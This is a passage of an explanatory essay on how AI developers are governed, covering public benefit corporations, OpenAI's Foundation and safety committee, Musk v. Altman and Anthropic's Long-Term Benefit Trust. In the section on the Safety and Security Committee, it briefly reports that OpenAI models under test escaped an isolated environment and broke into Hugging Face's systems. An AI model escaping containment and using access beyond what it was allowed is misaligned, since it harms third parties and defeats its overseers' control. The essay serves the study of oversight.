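If courts will accept almost any balance, the outcome depends on what directors want to do. The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita argued in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020) that directors will favour shareholders. Shareholders elect directors and can replace them. Directors and executives receive much of their pay in shares, and their next job may depend on the returns they produce in their current one. If the share price lags, activist investors or a hostile bidder may remove them. Nobody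 has comparable power to reward them for treating the public well. Bebchuk and Tallarita therefore expect directors to help other people only when it also benefits shareholders, as they would if shareholders were their only concern.

With Kobi Kastiel, they tested this on more than 100 sales of American companies to private equity firms, all governed by state laws that let directors consider employees and other groups when deciding on a sale. The directors negotiated gains for shareholders, and often for executives and themselves, but seldom secured any protection for employees against layoffs. This is good evidence that permission alone changes little. It applies less directly to PBCs, whose directors have a duty to balance shareholders' interests with those of others, and whose founders chose the form, perhaps because they meant to use it.

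The argument also depends on who appoints the board. Shareholders of a public benefit corporation elect its directors by default, so the legal form does not give directors the separate will that Madison wanted. For this reason, OpenAI and Anthropic gave other bodies the power to appoint directors. Changing who appoints directors removes only one incentive to favor shareholders, since directors who hold shares still gain when the price rises.

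The best defence of the PBC is that it permits what an ordinary board might be afraid to do. Weiss replies that ordinary boards have little to fear, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*'s 2025 survey of AI law, reports that many scholars regard the form as nearly redundant. But directors act on what they think the law is. If many of them wrongly believe that they must always choose the most profitable course, a statute that plainly permits other choices may change their decisions, even if it would rarely change a judge's ruling.

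The PBC form also lets directors give their real reasons for a decision, and outsiders can then hold them to those reasons in the next case. An ordinary board that delays a model out of concern for the public is safest if it describes the delay as good business. Habermas described the reverse, in which a company uses public relations to present its business aims as public-spirited.

There is little experience from which to judge who is right. Ortutay names three listed public benefit corporations: the glasses seller Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva Systems. All are far smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told her that the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly.

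### How decent shareholders can end up with a harmful company

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales gave a different reason to expect public missions to fade, one that does not depend on unusual greed. They use the term "amoral drift" to describe how a listed company can lose its social commitments even when most of its owners share them. They think companies should serve their shareholders' overall welfare, including their concern for others. Milton Friedman held instead that companies should pursue only profit and leave social problems to governments and individuals. Hart and Zingales disagree because governments cannot regulate every harm, and because it is often cheaper for a company to avoid doing harm than for someone else to repair it later. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* gives the example of burning less coal instead of scrubbing pollution out of the air.

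Suppose shareholders vote on a policy change that would add 100 to their company's profit and do 150 of harm to outsiders. One shareholder owns 10% of the company and cares about other people's welfare half as much as her own. If the change passes, she gains 10. The other shareholders gain 90 and outsiders lose 150, so other people lose 60 overall, which she counts as a loss of 30. Her total is 10 − 30 = −20, so she votes against the change. If the other shareholders feel as she does, the company rejects it.

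Now a bidder who plans to adopt the policy offers to buy the company for 50 more than its current value. The shareholder would receive 5 of that premium. We assume that shareholders who refuse to sell gain nothing if the bid succeeds. If enough of the others are going to sell anyway, her refusal costs her 5 and prevents no harm. If she knew that her shares would decide the outcome, she would refuse, because a sale would leave other people worse off by 55 overall (the other sellers gain 45, the bidder gains 50 and outsiders lose 150). She gives that loss half weight, so it counts as 27.5 against her premium of 5. But if she is unsure whether her shares are decisive, and the bid will succeed if they are not, she does better by selling whenever she puts the chance that they are decisive below about 18%.

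The same shareholder behaves differently when voting than when selling. A vote affects her only if it is decisive, so she can safely vote her conscience, but a sale earns her the premium whether or not it is decisive. Someone with 10% might sometimes be decisive, but in a company with millions of small shareholders who each expect most of the others to sell, almost nobody will feel responsible for the result.

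If a board keeps the cleaner policy, a bidder could make the company worth more by changing that policy, and the directors may lose control. Directors who foresee this can protect themselves by making the change first. Hart and Zingales add that boards may do so even without a bidder, because directors think they have a duty to maximise the share price.

### What closes this route and what stays open

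A company can be set up so that a bidder cannot buy control of it. Founders can keep shares with extra votes, as Alphabet's have done. A charitable foundation or trust can appoint the board, so that buying the ordinary shares does not bring the power to replace most directors. A charter can also prohibit particular conduct, although such a clause is hard to write for products that do not yet exist. PBC status is a weaker barrier than any of these, because it lets directors refuse a high bid but does not stop shareholders from electing new directors who will accept it.

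All of these structures transfer power from shareholders to someone else, so they protect a mission only as well as that person does. A founder with a majority of the votes can use them equally to resist a harmful bidder or shareholders who want a safer policy.

Other pressures do not depend on shareholders' votes. Investors can refuse to provide the new capital a developer needs, and customers can move to a rival that releases sooner. The chapter in the *Harvard Law Review* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against the wrong people, since employees and technology suppliers can have large stakes in future profits, and employees can cripple a company by leaving, as suppliers can by withholding computing power.

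Limiting investors' profits reduces what they gain from a harmful policy, but it can also give them a reason to oppose a beneficial one. OpenAI capped its investors' returns under an earlier structure. In an example from Weiss, a startup worth $100 million has two equal owners, and its managers propose a safety feature. The feature has a 50% chance of raising the company's value to $120 million, perhaps by preventing lawsuits, and a 50% chance of lowering it to $90 million. On average it adds $5 million. An owner without a cap expects to gain $2.5 million and supports it. An owner whose payout is capped at $50 million gains nothing if the feature succeeds and loses $5 million if it fails. That owner expects to lose $2.5 million, and so has a financial reason to block a measure that is good for both the company and the public.

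A very low cap removes this problem because the owner receives the same amount whatever happens, but few investors would accept those terms. Caps also don't limit what investors earn in other ways. A chip company that owns shares in a developer may care more about selling it chips than about the return on those shares.

Some scholars would use debt instead. Under one proposal, a company borrows money that it does not have to repay if it meets its social goals. Under another, cheap loans turn into shares if the founders abandon the mission, which reduces everyone else's stake. Under either, people who push the company away from its mission would stand to lose money. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter doubts that private startups could find enough lenders willing to accept a low return for the sake of a mission. Anthropic can now reach ordinary savers through the stock market, which weakens that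 objection, but small lenders who support the mission are still unlikely to lend as much as Anthropic raised by selling shares.

### Alphabet and xAI

Google DeepMind has a public mission but no legal structure of its own to protect it. Google bought DeepMind, then an independent London laboratory, in 2014. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years asking for more autonomy. They had proposed a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use, arguing that no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google ended the talks that spring. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group, Google Brain, and chose DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to lead the combined laboratory.

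DeepMind's founders negotiated after selling the company, when their main bargaining power was the threat to leave. Status as a public benefit corporation (PBC) alone would not have helped them much, because a parent that owns every share of a PBC elects all the directors and is the only shareholder that can sue to enforce the mission.

Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of its votes through shares with ten votes each, so no hostile bidder can take over the company in the way Hart and Zingales describe. This protects whatever policy Page and Brin prefer, but Alphabet's legal form does not oblige them to prefer a cautious one. Google's 2004 prospectus featured the motto "Don't Be Evil", which, Ortutay notes, was not legally binding. Some Google DeepMind staff who object to military contracts have turned to labour law for a say. Two unions have applied to a British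 arbitration body on their behalf, according to a *WIRED* report that Bot Mutiny summarises.

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, initially had more legal protection for its mission than DeepMind ever had, but gave it up. Musk set up the company in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had ended this status by May 2024 without announcing it. Musk had sued OpenAI a few months before the change, accusing it of abandoning its founding mission for profit.

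xAI merged with the rocket company SpaceX in early 2026 and took the name SpaceXAI in July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). Its parent, SpaceX, is a Texas corporation (SpaceX, 2026, *Form S-1*). SpaceX sold shares to the public in June, and Musk holds 84% of the votes, according to the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026, *AI*). In October the boards of SpaceX and Musk's car company, Tesla, formed special committees to explore a merger (Dow, 2026, *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders*). Parekh estimates that Musk could have about 74% of the votes in the combined company if his SpaceX shares keep their extra voting power.

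Delaware companies can also drop their public benefit status. Until 2020, two-thirds of the shares had to approve the change. Now the ordinary rule for amending a charter applies, so the board must propose the change and a majority of the votes must approve it, unless the charter sets a higher threshold. At Anthropic, the founders hold 50.1% of the general vote and the trust elects most of the directors. Under the ordinary rule, the founders could approve the change without any other shareholder's vote, but only after a board with a trust-elected majority had proposed it.

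## The charity that controls OpenAI

OpenAI Group PBC cannot change the public benefit named in its charter unless a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, agrees in writing. The Foundation has no shareholders, and the attorneys general of two states can take it to court if it neglects its purpose. These are strong formal protections for the mission, but nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of the company they are meant to control, and almost everything the Foundation owns is a stake in that company.

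### From research charity to capped profit

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. They worried about advanced AI being controlled by any one person or for-profit company, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). By 2017 they had decided they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers. Elon Musk, who gave the charity $38 million over several years, wanted control. The others refused, and he left the board in 2018.

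OpenAI created the for-profit arm in 2019 as a "capped-profit" company. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond the cap belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the enterprise. Only a minority of its directors could hold a financial stake in the new company, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI advised investors to view their investments in the spirit of a donation, but Microsoft still invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023.

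The voting rule amounted to compulsory recusal, which is stricter than anything the law on public benefit corporations requires. But it covered only directors. Employees received part of their pay as claims on the company's profits, and nobody had planned for what they might do if the board put those profits at risk.

### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The board had six members, including Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. The other four were the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave no examples.

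Nobody had the legal power to overrule the four directors who had voted Altman out. Investors had no vote, and Microsoft had no seat on the board. But investors pressed for Altman's return, Microsoft offered jobs to him and any colleagues who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too. By the night of 21 November the board had agreed to take Altman back. Bret Taylor became chair, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four who remained a director.

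In March 2024, a law firm hired by the new board reported that the old directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Altman then rejoined the board.

Money was one of the pressures. Employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and few buyers would have paid that for a company without its chief executive or most of its engineers. But employees were also loyal to Altman and angry at a board that would not explain itself, so nobody can say how much the money mattered.

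The directors also made mistakes unrelated to OpenAI's structure. They had not prepared the staff or Microsoft, and they did not explain their reasons, so other people offered their own explanations. Toner later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, which suggests that the directors had trouble finding out what the company was doing long before they tried to remove its chief executive. A better-informed board that published its reasons might have won, though one episode isn't enough to tell. The episode does show that a board has little practical power to dismiss an executive if most of the staff would leave in response.

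### Why a charity cannot simply become a company

A charity must use its assets for the purpose stated in its founding document. Donors give money, and governments give up tax on it, to support that purpose. The directors may not give these assets to themselves, their friends or investors. They may sell an asset, but only for a fair price, and the charity must use the proceeds for the same purpose.

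American states rely on the attorney general to enforce charity law, because donors have usually given up their rights along with their money and the beneficiaries are often too numerous or too vaguely defined to bring a case. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state, wherever they are incorporated. The public cannot sue the directors of a public benefit corporation, but under charity law these two elected officials can act on its behalf.

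In 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Investors had just put in $6.6 billion on terms that assumed a conversion. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review that October, hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. In 2025 OpenAI dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's control. Both attorneys general then agreed, on conditions, not to object to a recapitalisation, which exchanged old claims on the company for new ones. OpenAI completed it on 28 October 2025.

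The two attorneys general changed OpenAI's structure more than any other outside check had. They could go to court and demand documents, and they did not depend on OpenAI for their jobs. But California also had something to gain. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which records OpenAI's promises, opens by listing thousands of jobs, over a billion dollars a year in benefits to the state's economy, and future tax revenue. OpenAI's first promise is to keep both headquarters in California. That helps the attorney general supervise the charity, but it also means the state was negotiating to protect both assets meant to benefit humanity and a large local employer.

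### Votes without shares

The recapitalisation replaced the capped claims with ordinary shares. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, at closing the Foundation held 26% (worth about $130 billion), Microsoft held roughly 27%, and other investors and current and former employees held 47%. The Foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

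The charity gave up a great deal for this. Under the old structure it would have received everything above the caps, so its share would have grown as OpenAI became more successful. Now other shareholders get most of any increase in OpenAI's value, however large. But the charity owns something it can sell today, while its old claim might never have paid anything.

The Foundation controls the company's board through a separate share class, Class N, which carries the sole right to appoint directors. Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, point out that the Foundation could sell its whole 26% and still choose the board. (Both belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 organisations that pressed California to intervene.) A bidder who bought every ordinary share could not appoint any directors,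 so no one can gain control by buying shares, as Hart and Zingales feared, unless the Foundation's board gives up its Class N shares, a decision the memorandum leaves to that board.

The memorandum gives the Foundation the "sole" power to appoint directors but only "the power" to remove them, so other shareholders could also hold a right to remove directors. They could not choose the replacement, but the threat of removal might still influence a director who wanted to stay.

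The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the business or its material assets, or create most kinds of new shares with a vote on directors. The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or a weakening of its special shares. The attorney general may hire experts at the Foundation's expense during that period, but would have to persuade a judge in San Francisco to block the change.

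### What directors may weigh

The most unusual condition requires OpenAI's charter to suspend the directors' usual duty to balance interests when they decide on "safety and security issues". In those decisions, directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' potential gains or any other interest.

Not For Private Gain (2026), by a coalition of lawyers that opposed the original restructuring, calls the ban on considering stockholders' financial interests in safety decisions the most important concession that the attorneys general secured. Read literally, the ban even stops the company's board from considering the Foundation's own wealth in those decisions, since the Foundation is also a stockholder.

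The clause has two weaknesses. OpenAI has not said publicly what counts as a safety and security issue. Under the memorandum, the term includes anything the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee decides in that role, but the committee cannot decide on matters that nobody brings to it. The price of a product is presumably a commercial question, and the release of a dangerous model a safety question. A Pentagon contract or a cut in testing time could be either, and whoever classifies it also decides whether financial interests may be considered.

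The other weakness is that directors can reach the decision shareholders want as long as they give a different reason for it. A director may not argue for an early release because shareholders would profit, but she may argue that a delay would let a less careful rival take the lead, which would be bad for humanity. That is the argument for staying at the frontier, and although it refers only to the mission, it usually leads to the decision investors want.

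### Nine of eleven directors

After the recapitalisation the Foundation had eight directors: Taylor, Altman, D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Nicole Seligman. All but Kolter also joined the company's board. In July 2026 OpenAI added two bank executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. In September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a researcher who had led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) until 2021, to its board only. This gives the Foundation eleven directors, nine of whom serve on both boards.

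If a simple majority of the Foundation's full board could replace the company's directors, it would take six votes. All eleven board members except Kolter and Christiano also sit on the company's board, so at least four of those nine would have to vote against themselves or their closest colleagues. Madison wanted each branch of government to have a will of its own, and it is hard to see how the Foundation could have one separate from the company's.

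OpenAI's main stated reason for the overlap is to avoid "fragmented governance". This reason has some merit, because the directors of 2023 knew too little about the company, and people who attend its board meetings will learn of problems sooner. But Kolter and Christiano attend those meetings as non-voting observers, and Kolter receives everything the company's directors receive. If observers can be that well informed, the Foundation does not need nine people with two sets of duties to stay informed.

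The memorandum's remedies for the overlap are mild. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training from the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers on their duties to each board. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies. Vélez and Vince both run businesses that buy from OpenAI, and several directors and executives have outside investments in firms that do business with it.

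Christiano's appointment followed a promise to have a second Foundation-only director within a year. It clearly met Delaware's condition that at least two of the Foundation's directors stay off the company's board. Under California's slightly different wording, "at least one current NFP director", meaning a director of the nonprofit, would serve only on the nonprofit's board, in addition to Kolter. If "current" meant current in October 2025, one of the existing directors should have left the company's board. *Our structure* supports this reading by describing a second Foundation director who would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board. Adding a newcomer was an easier way to comply, and it left the number of people who sit on both boards unchanged.

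Paul Christiano may have more influence than his one vote in eleven suggests. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) reports his view that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on a path to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His public position gives him a reason to resist commercial pressure that does not depend on shares. He also advises the US government's centre for AI standards, and the OpenAI Foundation announced that he will recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations in that job.

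### The Safety and Security Committee

This committee holds the Foundation's strongest day-to-day power. Its chair is Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee can demand changes to the company's safety measures and stop the release of a model, even one allowed under OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review.

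That answers what the committee can stop, at least for releases. He also testified that the company had not resisted. Management may respect the committee, or the committee may have asked only for delays that management could easily accept. The length of the delays and the reasons for them would help show which, but OpenAI has published neither. Even so, the delays are better evidence than the 2023 dismissal that the Foundation can change what the company does. Delaying one model threatens no jobs and little of anyone's wealth, so staff have much less reason to revolt than they did in 2023.

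The committee is less independent in how its members are appointed. The Foundation's board chooses them, and Altman sits on that board. Jay Peters of The Verge listed the members in 2024 as Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, and Christiano has since joined them. If those four have stayed, three of the five members are also directors of the company, but Delaware's conditions keep the chair off the company's board.

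The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they have any staff of their own. The memorandum offers a remedy by requiring the company to lend the Foundation people and technology free of charge when the Foundation reasonably needs them, and the Foundation decides any disagreement about what it needs. But borrowed staff would be checking the work of the employer they will return to, and the Foundation is rich enough to hire its own. Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the Foundation's job differently when he testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

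The committee's knowledge depends on what the company notices and passes on. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff had seen suspicious activity weeks earlier and decided they did not have to stop it. The company took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible for the break-in.

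The models had not been released, so a power over releases could not have prevented the break-in. But the committee's remit also covers development, and it could have insisted on better isolation and monitoring during tests. It is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs. If nobody had, that was the main failure, and more legal power would not have fixed it.

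OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the incident and held back certain larger training runs for longer, restarting a large one on 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Toner called the pause a positive sign, and adds that nothing guaranteed enough time before later releases. Pausing costs money for a company racing its rivals, so the pause is some evidence of restraint. If the committee ordered it, it is evidence that the check works, but if management chose it and told the committee afterwards, it is evidence of management's caution, which could change with the managers. SecurityBrief US reports that OpenAI said it was regularly briefing the committee on its new controls, which is consistent with either explanation.

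The committee is weakest on publication, because the memorandum gives it no right to tell the public what it has found or refused. The company writes the required annual report on progress towards the mission, and company executives and Foundation directors meet the attorney general in private. The public learned of the two formal delays because Kolter testified under oath in a lawsuit.

### A charity with one very large investment

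The Foundation held about $167 billion at the end of 2025, which made it the largest American charity by estimated assets. The figure comes from a tax filing that The New York Times obtained and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) excerpts. About $140.2 billion of the total was equity in the company, and $26.8 billion was rights to more shares. The Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025.

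That is roughly 25 cents for every $1,000 it held, but the comparison is a little unfair because the Foundation started 2025 with about $14 million on hand, received its shares at the end of October, and could not easily have turned them into cash by December. Its giving has since grown. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a Chinese news item from December 2026, reports that the Foundation approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million.

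Even $1 billion is only 0.6% of the Foundation's year-end holdings. American law requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets a year, which for the Foundation would have been more than $8 billion. But it does not count as a private foundation, so it can legally keep nearly all its assets and wait for the shares to rise.

The stake gives the charity a commercial interest of its own. If OpenAI's value fell by $100 billion after a cautious decision, a 26% holding would lose $26 billion, over 600 times what the Foundation gave away in 2025. The warrant is an even stronger incentive to raise OpenAI's value, because it pays only if the share price rises more than tenfold from a level that valued the company at about $500 billion. That would make OpenAI worth roughly $5 trillion, before allowing for new shares. *Our structure* presents this as a benefit that aligns incentives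 "around impact and growth".

This matters even if no director is greedy. The money is for curing diseases and protecting people from the harms of AI, so a director could choose the more profitable course in good conscience, believing that the grants would do more good than caution would. That belief might sometimes be correct, but the director would still have a conflict of interest in Thompson's sense.

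The company could also use the charity's money for its own ends. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Not For Private Gain notes that Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute company money. If OpenAI's business would otherwise have paid, the Foundation's contribution saved the business money and left less for everyone else.

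The Foundation could reduce its financial interest by gradually selling ordinary shares and investing the proceeds elsewhere, since its Class N votes do not depend on owning those shares. It would miss part of any future rise in the share price, and large sales could lower that price. Other shareholders might also be uneasy about a controller that no longer shares their losses. Aguilar and Bracy want the US securities regulator to make OpenAI explain such risks before it sells shares to the public. But a charity that controls a company for safety reasons should probably not depend on a rising share price to fund its other work.

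### Musk v. Altman

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, and later added Microsoft as a defendant. He claimed that the two men had breached a charitable trust by abandoning OpenAI's founding mission and had unjustly enriched themselves. He wanted the court to remove both from their posts, undo the for-profit structure and make OpenAI and Microsoft pay as much as $150 billion to the Foundation.

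OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had supported a for-profit arm himself, that his donations had come with no conditions, and that he was trying to hurt a competitor of xAI, the AI company he had founded well before he sued.

After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, a nine-member jury took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to decide unanimously that Musk had sued after the legal deadline. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the case. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that the jurors did not need to decide the claim that Microsoft had helped with the alleged breach. They also did not need to decide OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself tried to hire away its staff.

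Both sides then claimed more than the jury had found. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said the finding confirmed that the suit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk wrote that nobody who had followed the case could doubt that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, and that the only question was when they had done it. The verdict form covered only the time limit, according to The Decoder (2026). No court has decided whether OpenAI betrayed its charitable purpose. Musk said he would appeal.

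The case still suggests the limits of private enforcement. It took one of the world's richest men to bring it, he had an obvious commercial motive, and he lost because he sued too late. The attorneys general were not parties and can still enforce the promises OpenAI made to them. The testimony may have been the trial's most useful result, because it gave outsiders their best view so far of how the Foundation works.

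### The critics' report card

A year after the recapitalisation, critics published the *OpenAI Report Card*, a website that grades OpenAI on its promises. It appears to come from the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, since some of the site's documents are on the same file host as the coalition's letters. The *Report Card* concludes that nobody could realistically have expected OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profit under this structure, and that the year's events proved this.

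The site counts two directors out of eleven who serve only the Foundation, which matches OpenAI's announcements. It grades OpenAI as having met the minimum but not the intent. It is less fair in calling Christiano's appointment last-minute, because the appointment came about seven weeks before the deadline.

It wrongly states that OpenAI dropped safety from the nonprofit's mission as part of the restructuring. The change was to the wording of a tax form. In the memorandum, OpenAI promised not to change the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document. Not For Private Gain, which is critical of OpenAI, marks that promise as kept.

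The site lists four closures of safety teams over roughly two years, under a heading that accuses OpenAI of dismantling such teams "since" the agreement. OpenAI dissolved two of them, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, in 2024, before the agreement existed, so not all of the closures can be breaches of it, though they may still be worrying.

The memorandum requires the company to supply what the Foundation reasonably asks for. The site instead describes a duty on the Foundation to staff its safety committee properly. If the committee has too few people, the Foundation may not have asked for more, and the fault would then lie with its directors, most of whom sit on both boards. That would support the site's complaint about the overlap better than the duty it describes.

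When the deal was announced, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The old board tried to do so in 2023 and failed. The present committee has delayed at least two models, so "illusory" is now too strong. Tyler Whitmer, one of the lawyers behind Not For Private Gain, has been a vocal critic of the original plan. However, 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, which introduces an interview with him, describes the final arrangement as going "a fair way" towards protecting the mission.

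OpenAI argues that the charity still appoints every director, that the safety committee has real authority, and that the Foundation is stronger for having people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions", as it wrote of Christiano. Much of this could be checked against a contract between the Foundation and the company that specifies the decisions the committee may approve or refuse. The memorandum obliges OpenAI to give that contract to California's attorney general, but as of September 2026 the public had not seen it.

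## The trust that appoints most of Anthropic's directors

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) avoids the OpenAI Foundation's two main conflicts because it owns a single share that never pays anything and none of its trustees is a director of Anthropic. But the trust is weaker than the Foundation. The Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model, while the trust cannot because it has no authority over management or strategy. It chooses directors and gives advice, so its influence depends largely on what those directors do.

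### The design of 2023

When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it justified it by pointing to externalities, the costs and benefits of a deal for people who have no part in it. Customers and suppliers can bargain with an AI company over price and terms, but someone who loses their savings to criminals using the company's model had no chance to. Under ordinary company law, only shareholders can elect, remove and sue directors, so the larger the externalities, the worse the ordinary rules serve everyone else. Public benefit corporation (PBC) law lets directors consider the public, but Anthropic thought this was not enough because the law gives them no incentive to do so. Bebchuk and Tallarita make much the same criticism of laws that merely permit directors to be generous.

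Anthropic's answer was to create "a different kind of stockholder", a trust with votes but no money at stake. Anthropic meant the trust for extreme cases and did not expect it to interfere in everyday commercial decisions, where it thought profit and public benefit usually go together. The trust could, for example, make sure executives had good reason to check future models for catastrophic risks, or to protect them from theft by foreign states, before trying to be first to market.

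The trust's designers describe the LTBT as a "purpose trust" in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Most trusts hold property for particular people, who can sue a trustee for neglecting them. The LTBT's trustees run it to achieve a purpose, which is the same as Anthropic's. Because there are no such people to sue the LTBT's trustees, the trust agreement gives that power to others. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes the designers' account, which lists the company itself and groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough.

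Purpose trusts normally name someone to enforce them. The enforcers of Anthropic's trust are the company's management and investors, who are all on the commercial side and could presumably act only if the trustees broke the trust's rules. No one else would be entitled to complain if the trustees became too deferential to management. By contrast, two attorneys general oversee the OpenAI Foundation because it is a charity.

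Anthropic phased in the trust's power to elect directors. The trust could at first elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as set dates passed or the company raised certain sums. Anthropic promised it a majority within four years. The company wanted time to correct an experimental design, and it thought that a young business works better with fewer overseers. In the same deal, investors gained the right to elect one director.

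The trust also receives advance notice of some major actions. These include handing a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring a majority of the shares, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. It would most likely do so through the directors it elects, and advance notice gives it time to persuade or replace them.

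### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's public offering of November 2026 introduced new share classes, which the company listed on the front page of its prospectus. Lichtenberg (2026) describes many of the details in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | What it earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders, among others | General matters, one vote a share, but never more than 49.9% of the total | A full share of the company's value |
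| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | Nothing |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the total | Nothing |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | The same as Class A |
| T | The trust (one share) | Electing and removing four of the seven directors | Nothing |

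Three of the five share classes exist only to allocate power. Class N instead gives suppliers a stake in Anthropic's profits without a vote, though their other dealings with the company can still give them influence. When a supplier sells a Class N share to an unaffiliated buyer, the share generally becomes a Class A share, which carries a vote.

The Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million Class N shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) explains that the fund is separate from the trust. It will give to charitable organisations and may directly help people whom AI has harmed, such as workers who lose their jobs to it. Like the OpenAI Foundation, the fund will have more to give away if the share price rises. But it has no part in choosing directors, as the Foundation does, so its interest in the share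 price does not extend to the people who choose them.

The founders needed Class F because their stakes are small. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* puts chief executive Dario Amodei's stake at only about 2%. Each founder has roughly 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price, but these carry only a small share of the votes.

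Founders of technology companies often keep control after a public offering. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. In most such companies, the founders' special shares carry both extra votes and a claim on profits, so founders who sell them also lose power. Anthropic's Class F shares have no claim on profits, and issuing more stock does not dilute them. Lichtenberg estimates that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say over the controlling vote. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away most of their wealth. If they do, they will have less money tied to the company's share price while they run it, and will lose less if they run it badly.

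Public investors accepted the terms even though Anthropic warned them in the prospectus, which Lichtenberg quotes, that their votes would generally not affect any result. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the stock closed at $88.91 on its second day of trading, about 7% above the offer price.

### Working the votes

Anthropic fills its board through two separate elections. The trust elects four directors with its single Class T share, and nobody else ordinarily votes on those seats. The general vote fills the other three. In *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, Popular AI (2026) warns against adding the two powers together as if they were percentages of the same thing.

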